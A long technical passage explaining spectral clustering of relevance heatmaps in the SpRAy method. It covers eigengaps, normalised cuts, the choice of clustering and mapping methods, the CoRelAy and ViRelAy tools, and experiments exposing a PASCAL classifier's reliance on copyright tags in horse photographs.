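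In the third row, the heatmaps are the same, but nearly half of the 11 links cross between the trios, and the heuristic returns a single group. An eigengap therefore describes the graph the analyst built, and the choice of *k* can create or remove it. Von Luxburg knew of no useful theory about how the number of clusters and the number of neighbours interact once the graph is connected.

The eigenvalues changed only slightly, however, when Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the graph's 0-or-1 entries with the distances between neighbours.

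### Eigenvalues as the cost of a cut

The second eigenvalue has another interpretation, in terms of cutting the graph in two. The obvious way to divide a graph is to remove the links with the smallest total weight. In practice this often separates one poorly connected heatmap from all the others. The *normalised cut* avoids such divisions by comparing the weight of the removed links with the size of each part:

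$$\text{Ncut}(A, B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

Here cut(*A*, *B*) is the total weight of the links between the parts, and vol(*A*) is the sum of the degrees in *A*. In the graph with one added link, each trio has a volume of 7, so separating the trios gives a normalized cut of 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286. Splitting off $h_1$ alone removes two links and leaves parts with volumes of 2 and 12, which gives 2/2 + 2/12 = 1.17.

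Finding the smallest normalised cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for all large graphs, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. A cut can be described by giving each heatmap $i$ one of two numbers, $x_i$, such as 1 for the first trio and −1 for the second. Then $x'Lx$ is 4, because only the added link has different numbers at its ends, and dividing by $x'Dx$, which is 14, gives 0.286 again. The easier problem lets the $x_i$ take any values whose average weighted by degree is zero. The smallest possible ratio is then the second eigenvalue, 0.205, which can never exceed the smallest normalised cut.

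A large second eigenvalue rules out a balanced division of the graph that cuts few links. A small one means that some division cuts few links, but the eigenvector may give a different division that cuts more. von Luxburg describes an example first studied by Guattery and Miller, a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing. When the graph has 400 points, the best balanced cut removes two links, while unnormalised spectral clustering cuts the ladder lengthwise and removes 100. She says spectral clustering is popular because its linear algebra is simple, not because its cuts are good.

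The normalised cut is also the sum of two probabilities. Suppose a walker moves at every step to a linked heatmap chosen at random. Over a long walk, a step that starts in one trio has a 1/7 chance of ending in the other, and the normalised cut adds this chance for the two trios. A group in this sense is a set of heatmaps in which the walker stays for a long time. Each eigenvalue λ corresponds to a pattern in the walker's probable location, and the size of that pattern is multiplied by 1 − λ at each step. The imbalance between the trios has an eigenvalue of 0.205, so it shrinks to about 80 percent of its size each time. A pattern with an eigenvalue near 1 disappears almost at once.

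### The synthetic demonstration

Lapuschkin and colleagues recreated an example from von Luxburg's tutorial to show how the gap depends on the separation of the groups. They drew points on a line from four normal distributions centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8 and plotted the ten smallest eigenvalues for three values of the standard deviation, σ. Here σ is the spread of the data, not the width of a kernel, which is also written σ.

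| Standard deviation | Distance from a centre to the halfway point | Share of an inner group beyond its halfway points | Eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 5 standard deviations | almost none | Four exact zeros, then a distinct gap |
| 0.4 | 2.5 standard deviations | 1.2 percent | Four small values, no longer all zero, then a clear gap |
| 0.8 | 1.25 standard deviations | 21 percent | No distinct gap |

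The middle columns, calculated from the normal distribution, help explain the results. At 0.4, the density of points halfway between the two inner centres is about 9 percent of the density at the centres. At 0.8 it is about 84 percent, so the points form nearly one long mass with shallow dips. The heuristic fails there, but the number of groups is also harder to determine. Von Luxburg notes that even a person looking at the histogram of her most blurred example could not easily tell how many groups there should be.

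The demonstration is also favourable because the four groups have the same spread and equal spacing, and each point has only one coordinate, whereas a pooled heatmap has 400. It shows that the gap fades as groups overlap, but it doesn't test whether the gap can reveal a small group next to a large one, as a search for a rare confounder requires.

### Why a large gap suggests a stable partition

The usual justification for the heuristic comes from perturbation theory, the study of how eigenvalues and eigenvectors change when a matrix changes slightly. It begins with an ideal graph of *m* disconnected groups, whose first *m* eigenvectors identify the groups exactly. It then treats the observed graph as the ideal one plus a disturbance *H* caused by stray links. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the disturbance can turn the space spanned by those eigenvectors:

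$$\|\sin\Theta\| \le \frac{\|H\|}{\delta}$$

The left side is the sine of the largest angle between the old space and the new one, and $\|H\|$ is the size of the disturbance. δ is the distance between an interval containing the first *m* eigenvalues, before and after the disturbance, and the remaining eigenvalues of the ideal matrix. When the disturbance is small, δ is close to the eigengap, so the same disturbance changes the space less when the eigengap is large.

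For example, the link between $h_3$ and $h_4$ changes $L_{\text{sym}}$ by an amount of size 0.378. The first two eigenvalues now lie between 0 and 0.205, and the next ideal eigenvalue is 1.5, so δ is 1.295. The theorem guarantees an angle of at most 17 degrees (a sine of at most 0.29). The actual angle is about 8 degrees, and the two trios remain easy to tell apart.

An analyst with real heatmaps can't do this calculation, because the ideal graph and the disturbance are unknown. The analyst has only the observed gap, which shows how well the result would withstand a further disturbance. *Measuring the stability of spectral clustering* (2019) shows that the gap divided by √2 is the distance from the Laplacian to the nearest symmetric matrix in which the gap has closed. However, most such matrices don't correspond to any graph with the same links. If only the weights of existing links can change,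 the distance is often much larger, so the eigengap can understate the stability of a partition. The paper proposes choosing the number of clusters for which this second distance is greatest.

In a 0-or-1 neighbour graph, a small change in the heatmaps usually adds or removes links instead of changing their weights. A stability measure that keeps the set of links fixed misses these changes.

Stable groups also need not correspond to different strategies. The perturbation argument supports treating the groups as real features of the graph, but even a stable division between the portrait and landscape photographs with a source tag would not mean that the classifier uses two strategies for them.

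### Groups of very different sizes

The argument requires an eigengap, which distinct groups don't guarantee. When a graph has several components, its eigenvalues are those of all the components put together. The first eigenvalue after the zeros is therefore the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of any component, and it belongs to the group that would be easiest to divide further. One loosely connected group can make the gap small even when all the others are tightly connected. *A Performance Guarantee for Spectral Clustering* (2020) uses a quantity closely related to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue in its error bound, along with a measure of how unequal the groups are in size.

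In *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering* (2006), Nadler and Galun give an example that resembles the search for a rare confounder. They drew 1,000 points from three round clouds in the plane, one wide (standard deviation 2) and two small (standard deviation 0.5, centres 2 apart). The second eigenvector separated the wide cloud from the small pair. The third and fourth described variation inside the wide cloud, and only the fifth separated the two small clouds. A search for three clusters using the first three eigenvectors would have missed that division.

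Patterns that fade more slowly have smaller eigenvalues. A random walker takes longest to cross from the wide cloud to the small ones, so that pattern has the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The patterns inside the wide cloud come next, because crossing it takes longer than moving between the two small clouds. A division between small groups may therefore fade faster than ordinary variation within a big one. In a class of horse photographs, the big group could be heatmaps of horses in many poses, and the classifier could rely on a different mark in each of the two small groups.

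Nadler and Galun report that clustering with five eigenvectors still gave unsatisfactory results. A kernel that widens neighbourhoods where points are sparse worked when each cloud had a third of the points, because the wide cloud was then sparse, but it failed when the wide cloud held 80 percent of them. *Learning by Unsupervised Nonlinear Diffusion* (2018) finds that separating the small groups in its version of this data requires the sixth eigenvector after the constant one.

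### Nested groups and outliers

Some spectra have more than one gap because the data have groups within groups. For example, two unconnected copies of the six-heatmap graph with its added link have 12 eigenvalues, which begin 0, 0, 0.205, 0.205, 1.167. The gap after the second eigenvalue is 0.205, and the gap after the fourth is larger, at 0.962. The eigengap heuristic therefore gives four groups, the trios, although the two groups of six are equally real.

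The useful level depends on the question. If one pair of trios contains the portrait and landscape versions of a source tag, the coarse level matches the strategies better, because the fine level only adds the shape of the photograph. The Fisher vector heatmaps for horses produced two apparent gaps, after the third and fourth eigenvalues. An analyst who reports only the largest gap discards information in the spectrum.

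Outliers cause the opposite problem, because they add zero eigenvalues that have little to do with strategies. Each component adds one zero, whether it has seven members or 700. Under the 2019 rule, a single odd heatmap can't form a component, but *k* + 1 near-duplicate photographs can. In some of the tests in *High Dimensional Cluster Analysis Using Path Lengths* (2017), small disconnected pieces near the edge of a large structure each took up a cluster, while the large structure stayed undivided despite the detail inside it.

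One remedy is to ask for many clusters and discard the tiny ones. The experiments in *Improving Spectral Clustering using the Asymptotic Value of the Normalised Cut* (2017) start with 30 clusters and treat any with fewer than *n*/200 points as outliers. For a class of 3,000 heatmaps, that threshold is 15, so a cluster of ten photographs with the same watermark would be discarded, although SpRAy is partly meant to find such clusters. Setting tiny clusters aside for inspection and recomputing the eigenvalues without them seems better than discarding them.

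### Variation without groups

A feature can also vary smoothly without forming groups. Delzer and Bender's watermark, for instance, could have any opacity from invisible to solid. Suppose 31 heatmaps form a chain in which each is linked only to the next fainter and the next bolder one. The eigenvalues of $L_{\text{sym}}$ for a chain of *n* heatmaps are $1 - \cos(\pi j/(n-1))$ for *j* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here they begin 0, 0.005, 0.022, 0.049, 0.086, 0.134. Each step is slightly larger than the last, so no gap stands out to indicate a number of clusters.

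Several of these values are close to zero even though the chain has no separate groups, because cutting a chain anywhere near the middle removes only one link. The normalised cut there is about 0.067, less than a quarter of the value for separating the two trios. Small eigenvalues alone are therefore weak evidence of clusters, and they become weaker evidence as the set grows. In a chain of 301 heatmaps, the second eigenvalue is about 0.00005. Normalising the Laplacian doesn't remove this effect of size, so comparing second eigenvalues between a small class and a very large one still needs care.

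Smooth variation can also hide a genuine group nearby. Nadler and Galun placed about 700 points in a long, thin strip and about 700 more in a small ball touching it. The normalised cut divided the strip across its length and left the ball attached to one of the halves. They proved that, because the strip was so thin, cutting it gave a lower normalised cut value than separating it from the ball, so the result was not an error of the spectral approximation. *Spectral graph clustering with inhomogeneous latent geometry* (2026) studies networks whose members vary continuously within each cluster, and likewise finds that the informative eigenvector need not be the second. Its algorithm uses several eigenvectors and then applies DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can follow an elongated cluster.

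### Working without a clear gap

A classifier can use Clever Hans strategies even when the eigenvalues show no gap between groups of heatmaps. If it uses the same confounder for every image in a class, the heatmaps may form one compact group, with the largest gap after the first eigenvalue. A strategy can also be too gradual to produce a clear gap. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier relied on plain backgrounds to recognise aeroplanes, and this was easier to see in the t-SNE map than in the eigenvalues.

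A sensible first check is to list the graph's components and their sizes, because zero eigenvalues and small nonzero ones have different causes. The next is to rebuild the graph with several values of *k*. As the six heatmaps show, a gap that stays in the same place across several values is better evidence than one that appears at only one value.

If the eigengap remains unclear, other criteria can suggest a number of clusters. Von Luxburg mentions the ratio of similarity within clusters to similarity between them, and the gap statistic, which compares the tightness of the clusters with that expected from data without groups. She also mentions stability methods, which cluster several samples of the data and check whether the results agree. The software described in R-universe's *Spectrum vignette* offers a "multimodality gap" alongside the eigengap. This method checks whether the values in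 each eigenvector fall into separate peaks, which is information the eigenvalues don't contain.

Nadler and Galun propose deciding whether to split one group at a time. Their coherence measure compares how long a random walk takes to settle within the whole group with how long it takes within each proposed part. If the walk settles much more slowly in the whole group than in the parts, the split is justified. This avoids choosing a single number of clusters for structures of very different sizes.

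In SpRAy, the number of clusters doesn't have to be exact, because a person looks at the results. An analyst who sees a source tag in two clusters can merge them, so asking for too many just takes some extra time. But with too few, tagged photographs can end up inside a large cluster of ordinary ones, where nobody may notice them. So when the eigenvalues are ambiguous, it is safer to try several numbers and favour the higher ones.

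When heatmaps form a smooth continuum, no number of clusters is right, and sorting the heatmaps works better than splitting them. In the chain of 31 heatmaps, the values of the second eigenvector rise or fall steadily from one end to the other. Sorting the heatmaps by these values would show the watermark growing bolder, while splitting them into two clusters at an arbitrary point would obscure this gradual change.

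## From the spectral embedding to labelled clusters

A single eigenvector can order heatmaps along a line. Several eigenvectors give each heatmap a position in a space of a few dimensions, where ordinary clustering methods can assign cluster labels. A person then examines the clusters and decides what strategy, if any, each one represents.

### Coordinates from eigenvectors

Each eigenvector of the Laplacian contains one number per heatmap. The first *q* eigenvectors are the columns of an *n* × *q* table Φ, called the *spectral embedding*. Row *i* contains the new coordinates of heatmap *i*. A pooled heatmap has 400 scores, but its row in the embedding may have only four or five numbers.

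For the six-heatmap graph with one link added between $h_3$ and $h_4$, the first two eigenvectors of $L_{\text{sym}}$ are:

| Heatmap | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | 0.378 | 0.445 |
| $h_2$ | 0.378 | 0.445 |
| $h_3$ | 0.463 | 0.322 |
| $h_4$ | 0.463 | −0.322 |
| $h_5$ | 0.378 | −0.445 |
| $h_6$ | 0.378 | −0.445 |

In the second column, one trio has positive values and the other has negative ones, so splitting the heatmaps at zero recovers the two groups. Either trio could be the positive one, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. The two heatmaps joined by the added link have the values closest to zero.

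The first column contains no information about groups. It is proportional to the square root of each heatmap's degree, so $h_3$ and $h_4$ stand out only because they have three links instead of two. The choice of Laplacian affects the clusters through this column. With $I - D^{-1}W$, the column is constant, so it no longer reflects degree. With $L_{\text{sym}}$, von Luxburg's tutorial rescales each row to length 1 before clustering, for much the same purpose.

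### Why curved groups become compact

Suppose two numbers describe each heatmap, and 20 heatmaps lie in two parallel rows of ten. Neighbours within a row are 1 apart and the rows are 3 apart, but the two ends of a row are 9 apart. A method that forms compact groups will therefore put the left halves of both rows together.

If each heatmap links to its two nearest neighbours, all the links stay within the rows, and the graph has two components. The eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1}W$ with eigenvalue zero give every member of a component the same value, so each row of ten maps to a single point in the embedding. The same would happen if the rows were bent into arcs or rings, because the embedding depends only on the links. Delzer and Bender note that the 2019 paper gives no reason for choosing spectral clustering, and suggest this ability to handle non-convex groups as a possible reason.

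The method needs a continuous chain of similar heatmaps within each group. If a feature's position varies gradually from one side of the image to the other across the photographs, the graph can connect the two extremes. If the feature appears only at the far left and the far right, there are no intermediate heatmaps to link them, and the embedding will probably show two groups.

### How many eigenvectors to keep

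The embedding usually uses one eigenvector for each expected cluster. Using more can group the wrong heatmaps together, as the six-heatmap example shows. With two eigenvectors, $h_3$ is 0.15 from $h_1$ and 0.64 from $h_4$. The third eigenvector, whose eigenvalue of 1.167 lies beyond the eigengap, separates the two linked heatmaps, $h_3$ and $h_4$, from the other four. Including it raises the distance from $h_3$ to $h_1$ to 0.87 and leaves the distance to $h_4$ unchanged. The best division into two compact clusters then puts $h_3$ and $h_4$ in one cluster and the other four heatmaps in the other, so each cluster contains heatmaps from both trios.

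Keeping all the eigenvectors removes all cluster structure, because every pair of rows is then √2 apart. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe clustering "the N eigenvectors", where N is the number of heatmaps, but they presumably mean the first few.

The *Example Project* in the documentation for CoRelAy, a software package that runs SpRAy, uses 32 eigenvectors and two clusters by default. Thirty of those eigenvectors may describe variation that has little to do with a division in two. But a small group may appear only in a later eigenvector, as in Nadler and Galun's three clouds. Trying several values of *q* therefore makes sense, as it does for the number of neighbours.

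### Assigning the labels

*k-means* is the most common way to assign labels. Here *k* is the number of clusters, not the number of neighbours in the graph. The method starts with *k* centres, assigns each heatmap to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance from the heatmaps to their centres, which favours round clusters of similar width. Every heatmap gets a label, however unusual it is. The result can depend on where the centres start, so software usually tries several starting positions.

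K-means can fail to separate a small cluster from a large one. Suppose 300 ordinary heatmaps are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and ten heatmaps with a source tag sit together at a distance of 1 from its end. Separating the tagged heatmaps leaves a total squared distance of 25. Cutting the ordinary ones in half and adding the tagged ones to the nearer half leaves about 21, so the better two-cluster solution mixes them. With three clusters, the tagged heatmaps form a separate cluster and the total falls to about 6. This is another reason to request more clusters than the eigengap indicates.

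*Agglomerative clustering* starts with each heatmap as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until it reaches a chosen number of clusters or a distance threshold. Its assumptions depend on how it measures distance between clusters. If it uses the distance between their closest members, it can follow a curved group, but a single stray heatmap between two groups can cause them to merge. Ward's rule merges the pair that least increases the total squared distance within clusters, so it favours compact clusters, as k-means does. The merges form a tree, which suits nested groups such as portrait and landscape photographs with the same tag.

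*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) applied agglomerative clustering with two clusters to handwritten digits, some of them coloured. In the two-dimensional embedding, the heatmaps of every class formed a crescent instead of round groups. A continuum with no clusters can produce this shape. For a simple chain, for example, the second and third eigenvectors trace a parabola.

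*DBSCAN* defines clusters by density. The analyst chooses a radius and a minimum count, and a heatmap is a core point if at least that many heatmaps, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and the remaining heatmaps are labelled noise. The analyst doesn't need to choose the number of clusters, and clusters can have any shape, but the same density threshold applies everywhere. In the two-dimensional embedding of the six heatmaps, a radius of 0.2 and a minimum of three give the two trios. Increasing the radius to 0.7 merges them, while keeping it at 0.2 and raising the minimum to four makes all six heatmaps noise.

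*HDBSCAN* does not need a fixed radius. It looks for clusters at every density level and keeps those that persist over a wide range of levels, so it can find both a tight group and a loose one in the same data. The analyst still sets a minimum cluster size.

| Method | Number of clusters | Shapes it suits | Main risk for a rare confounder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-means | Chosen in advance | Round, similar width | The large group is split instead |
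| Agglomerative | Chosen, or set by a distance | Depends on the merging rule | A merge absorbs the small group |
| DBSCAN | Follows from radius and minimum count | Any, at similar density | The group becomes noise |
| HDBSCAN | Follows from minimum size | Any, at varying density | A group below the minimum becomes noise |

SpRAy may label five photographs with the same unusual watermark as noise, so an analyst should inspect the noise heatmaps as well as the clusters. Later concept-based variants use Gaussian mixtures, which allow elliptical clusters. Researchers have compared some of these methods in tests with known confounders.

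### Drawing a map with t-SNE or UMAP

An embedding with more than two or three columns can't be plotted directly, so analysts use a second method to draw it in two dimensions. *t-SNE* converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours. In the original data, it uses a Gaussian kernel around each point and adjusts the width so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, called the *perplexity*. In the map, it uses a curve that falls off more slowly with distance. It then moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

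$$\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is a pair's probability in the original data and $q_{ij}$ is its probability in the map. If a pair has *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.0001, its term in the sum is 0.046. If the values are swapped, the term is only about −0.0005. Minimising the sum therefore strongly favours keeping true neighbours together, but does much less to make the placement of distant points accurate.

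*UMAP* builds a weighted nearest-neighbour graph and draws it in two dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. Like t-SNE, it adapts to the local density around each point.

These maps can show which heatmaps are probably close neighbours. The area of a cluster is a poor guide to how varied its members are, because both methods stretch dense regions and shrink sparse ones. UMAP also has a setting for how tightly points may pack in the map, which partly determines how compact a cluster looks. The distance between clusters is also unreliable, so a cluster at the edge of the map need not represent a more unusual strategy than one near the centre.

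Even an apparent gap may be misleading, because t-SNE can break a uniform group into small clumps at low perplexity. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a perplexity of 7 and say the method is robust to small changes in this value. Rerunning t-SNE with a much larger perplexity and a new random start would be a stronger check.

Anders and colleagues observe that promising clusters often lie far from the rest in the UMAP embedding, so distance is a useful guide to where to look first. But one cluster they found, of mannequins wearing stoles, was less clearly separated, and an analyst who examined only the distant clusters could have missed it.

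### What goes into the map

The 2019 procedure didn't draw its maps from the spectral embedding. Lapuschkin and colleagues turned the affinity matrix back into distances, using

$$\text{distance}_{ij} = \frac{1}{w_{ij} + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. With 0-or-1 affinities, this gives only two distances. If ε is 0.001, linked heatmaps are 0.999 apart and all others are 1,000 apart. Anders and colleagues instead gave t-SNE or UMAP the rows of Φ. The two approaches treat the six-heatmap graph with its added link very differently.

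| Pair | Steps along links | Distance from W (ε = 0.001) | Distance in two-column Φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$, $h_3$ | 1 | 0.999 | 0.15 |
| $h_3$, $h_4$ | 1 | 0.999 | 0.64 |
| $h_1$, $h_4$ | 2 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| $h_1$, $h_5$ | 3 | 1,000 | 0.89 |

In the distances computed from W, the stray link between the trios has the same length as a link within a trio, and a neighbour's neighbour is as far away as a heatmap from an unrelated group. t-SNE can still arrange the groups by combining many links, but the spectral embedding already uses the whole graph to distinguish links between groups from links within them.

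Using Φ for both the labels and the map also makes the colours match the visible groups more closely, but this agreement doesn't independently confirm the clusters. If Φ has too few columns to show a small group, the group will be missing from both. The agreement between clusters and maps in the 2019 paper has a similar limitation, since both came from W.

### Naming a strategy

The labels are only numbers, so a person has to name the strategies. Anders, Neumann and colleagues describe how they did this in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), which repeats the PASCAL analysis. They started with the t-SNE maps and looked for small outlying clusters, because a strategy used for only a few images may depend on a special feature they share. The map for birds was homogeneous, while the one for horses had several small groups at the bottom.

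They then opened some photographs from a drop-shaped group and saw a copyright notice at the bottom of each. This suggested a strategy but didn't prove there was one, since photographs can share a feature that the classifier ignores. Laying the heatmaps over the photographs showed that nearly all the positive relevance fell on the notice and that parts of the horses received negative relevance. The other outlying groups had the same problem with different notices.

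Naming a cluster's strategy requires the heatmaps because the photographs alone can suggest the wrong name. In the 2019 work, both classifiers did better on horse photographs that contained hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell on the hurdles, but the neural network's fell on the jumping horses and the riders' knees. "Detect a hurdle" would therefore be a reasonable name for a strategy of the Fisher vector classifier but not of the neural network.

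An average heatmap can help when a cluster has too many members to view. In the six-heatmap example, the average over all six is (.27, .27, .37, .10), which shows only a mild preference for the bottom left. The averages of the two trios, (.13, .13, .63, .10) and (.40, .40, .10, .10), show the separate patterns much more clearly. A cluster average still needs checking against individual members, because it blurs features whose position varies and can combine two patterns that never appear together in a single heatmap. The averages Lapuschkin and colleagues show are for whole classes, not clusters.

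Looking at images outside the cluster is useful too. If many of them contain the same tag, the cluster may represent a particular position or style of tag, and a broader name for the cluster would hide this.

A homogeneous map suggests a coherent strategy but not necessarily a robust one, since one confounder used throughout the class would give the same map. The 2021 paper says the homogeneous bird map can be interpreted as showing a "coherent and robust classification strategy", but birds were among the Fisher vector classifier's weaker classes.

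Like Delzer and Bender, Anders and colleagues also used the cluster labels to correct the model. Each misplaced heatmap gives that correction a wrong label, though a few may not affect the name given to a strategy.

### CoRelAy and ViRelAy

The journal version of *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source packages that cover the process. Zennit computes the heatmaps with LRP or another attribution method, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser.

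CoRelAy has a ready-made SpRAy pipeline whose steps an analyst can replace individually. By default, it does no preprocessing, computes Euclidean distances, links each heatmap to its ten nearest neighbours, and builds the symmetric normalised Laplacian. It then computes 32 eigenvectors and runs k-means on them. The analyst can substitute agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN for k-means, and add t-SNE and UMAP maps.

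Some of these defaults differ from the 2019 settings in important ways. There is no pooling unless the analyst adds it. With ten neighbours, a group needs at least 11 members to stand apart, compared with seven under the log(*n*) rule for a class of 300. The documentation's worked example also divides each heatmap by its total, which is risky for signed heatmaps.

The same example runs k-means with two, three, four and five clusters and draws both kinds of map, since a defect may be clearer in one than in the other. It analyses each class separately but suggests grouping images by predicted class to study misclassifications. CoRelAy can store intermediate results, so the number of clusters can be changed without recomputing the distances.

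ViRelAy displays the map in the centre, with the points coloured by cluster. The eigenvalues and a list of clusters with their sizes appear beside it. According to ViRelAy's *Basic Usage*, selecting points shows the corresponding images, their heatmaps or the two superimposed. The user can switch between clusterings and maps, and can share a selection as a link or a file so that a colleague can easily check the evidence behind a proposed name. ViRelAy supports only image data and expects heatmaps of the same shape as the images.

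### The cost for *n* heatmaps

Computing the heatmaps takes time proportional to *n*. Comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distance calculations, each over *d* cells, so the time for that step grows as $n^2 d$. Storing the full distance table takes memory proportional to $n^2$. Finding all the eigenvectors of a dense matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, but a nearest-neighbour graph has few links, so its matrix is sparse and specialised methods can find the first few eigenvectors much faster.

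The running time of the later steps depends on the method. Each round of k-means takes time proportional to the product of *n*, the number of clusters and the number of eigenvectors kept. Standard agglomerative clustering needs all pairwise distances, so its time grows at least as fast as $n^2$. Basic t-SNE also compares all pairs in every round, but common approximations reduce the time per round to about *n* log *n*.

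Working class by class uses much less memory. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, or roughly 1,300 per class. At eight bytes per number, a distance table for one class takes about 14 megabytes. A table for the whole collection would take about 13 terabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as all the class tables together. Anders, Neumann and colleagues report that a single machine is generally enough to run SpRAy, even on ImageNet.

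Computing the heatmaps would take under two hours at the LRP speed that Samek and colleagues measured on VGG-16. Inspecting the clusters by eye would take 83 hours, assuming five clusters per class and one minute per cluster. Anders and colleagues therefore ranked the classes by how well their clusters separated, so that people could start with the most suspicious classes.

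## The first experiments: photographs and Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues first applied SpRAy to two image classifiers and two networks that played Atari games. In most cases they already knew roughly what the clusters should show from reading individual heatmaps, so those results mainly serve as a check on the method. The exception was a flaw in how the neural network image classifier recognised aeroplanes, which they found only after clustering.

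### Two classifiers with different training

The classifier that relied on the source tag uses Fisher vectors. It first records the directions of brightness edges in many small, overlapping patches of a greyscale photograph. From the training photographs, it has learned 256 typical kinds of patch. For each kind, the Fisher vector lists how common it is in the new photograph and how the photograph's patches differ from it, both on average and in spread. The classifier computes one Fisher vector for the whole picture, one for each of three strips and one for each of four quarters, which gives about 330,000 numbers in total. For each PASCAL class, it multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

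The strips and quarters may help explain why the classifier relies on the tag. Each list is an average over the patches in its region, so a tag that covers 1 percent of the photograph covers about 4 percent of its quarter. The classifier can also give that quarter its own weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that this design encouraged the classifier to use features that stay in one part of the picture, such as water at the bottom or sky at the top.

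The neural network had already learned to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The researchers gave it 20 new outputs and continued training it on PASCAL photographs from the 2012 edition, while the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition. They tested both on the 2007 test photographs and measured average precision, in percent:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | Difference |
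| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 6.32 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 9.00 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

The two models were trained differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of their designs. ImageNet includes zebras and sorrel horses, so the network probably had good horse features before it saw any PASCAL photograph. The network also didn't train on the 2007 edition of PASCAL, in which a fifth of horse photographs carried the tag. It may have ignored the tag because it had better features to use, or because it had seen fewer tags.

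### What single heatmaps had already shown

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had reported the same precision figures and examined the same two types of model without clustering. (Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.) By looking at individual and average heatmaps, they found that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag for horses and on water for boats. They also found that this classifier recognised sheep by the wool's texture, whereas the network relied on the animal's outline.

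To measure how much each model used the surroundings of an object, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that PASCAL supplies around objects:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the box}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside the box}}$$

A high value means the model relied heavily on context. For the Fisher vector classifier, boats and aeroplanes had particularly high values, which the researchers attributed to water and sky. For the network, aeroplanes were among the classes with the lowest values. The researchers concluded that the network based its decisions on the object itself and ignored the context. The later SpRAy analysis showed that this was not entirely true for aeroplanes.

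### Horses

For horses, then, the researchers had a known answer to check SpRAy against. They clustered the Fisher vector heatmaps, the network's heatmaps and the photographs themselves:

| Data clustered | Gaps in the eigenvalues | What the map showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher vector heatmaps | After the third and the fourth | A main cloud and two separate groups with source tags |
| Network heatmaps | Largest after the first | One cloud, arranged mostly by how prominent the horse and rider were |
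| Photographs | Largest after the first | One cloud, arranged by scene and colour |

Using the Fisher vector heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four groups:

- photographs in which the relevance fell on a horse and rider;
- portrait photographs with a source tag;
- photographs in which it fell on wooden hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions;
- landscape photographs with a source tag.

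They describe only the two tag groups as clearly separate from the main cloud. That would explain the two gaps. The gap after the third eigenvalue would correspond to the main cloud and the two tag groups, and the gap after the fourth would add the hurdles. The tagged photographs all came from one online collection of horse pictures, and they formed two groups only because the tag's position in the grid differed. The four groups therefore amount to three strategies, since both tag groups reflect the same one.

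The tag was the expected result. The hurdles seem to have been a more useful addition, since according to the 2019 paper, SpRAy identified them as a feature the classifier used. They are also a different sort of confounder, because hurdles appear with horses outside this dataset too. A classifier that relies on them would still do well on pictures of showjumping but badly on pictures of horses in fields.

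The researchers then edited some images to test the role of the tag. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier missed the horse. The strong relevance in that corner disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. Removing the tag barely changed the network's score or heatmap. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the tag, it classified the picture as a horse. The version without the tag is an important control because a meadow is a likely background for a horse and could have caused the error alone.

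These edits show the tag's effect only in particular pictures, so the researchers also split the whole class of horse photographs into those with the tag and those without, and measured the share of each group that each model recognised. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged photographs, while the network's results differed little between the groups. The tagged photographs came from one source, so they could differ from the others in other ways too. Together with the edits, though, the comparison is strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

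Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed that comparing the models' scores would not have exposed the problem. They used a method that Rajalingham and colleagues had developed to compare object recognition in people, monkeys and neural networks. It singled out birds, dogs and sheep instead of horses, boats and aeroplanes.

Grouping the photographs by visible properties had another weakness. The network did better on horses with tall, narrow boxes, but many of those photographs showed a horse from the front in mid-jump, with a hurdle below it. Recall can't separate the effects of the pose, the hurdle and the shape of the box, so the researchers turned to the heatmaps.

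### Ranking the classes

Twenty classes and two models gave 40 sets of heatmaps. To decide where to look first, the researchers sorted the classes by the second eigenvalue of $L_{\text{sym}}$, from lowest to highest. A low value suggests that the class may contain well-separated groups. In most classes, the second eigenvalue was well above zero and the next few rose in roughly equal steps, which suggests that the heatmaps formed a single connected group.

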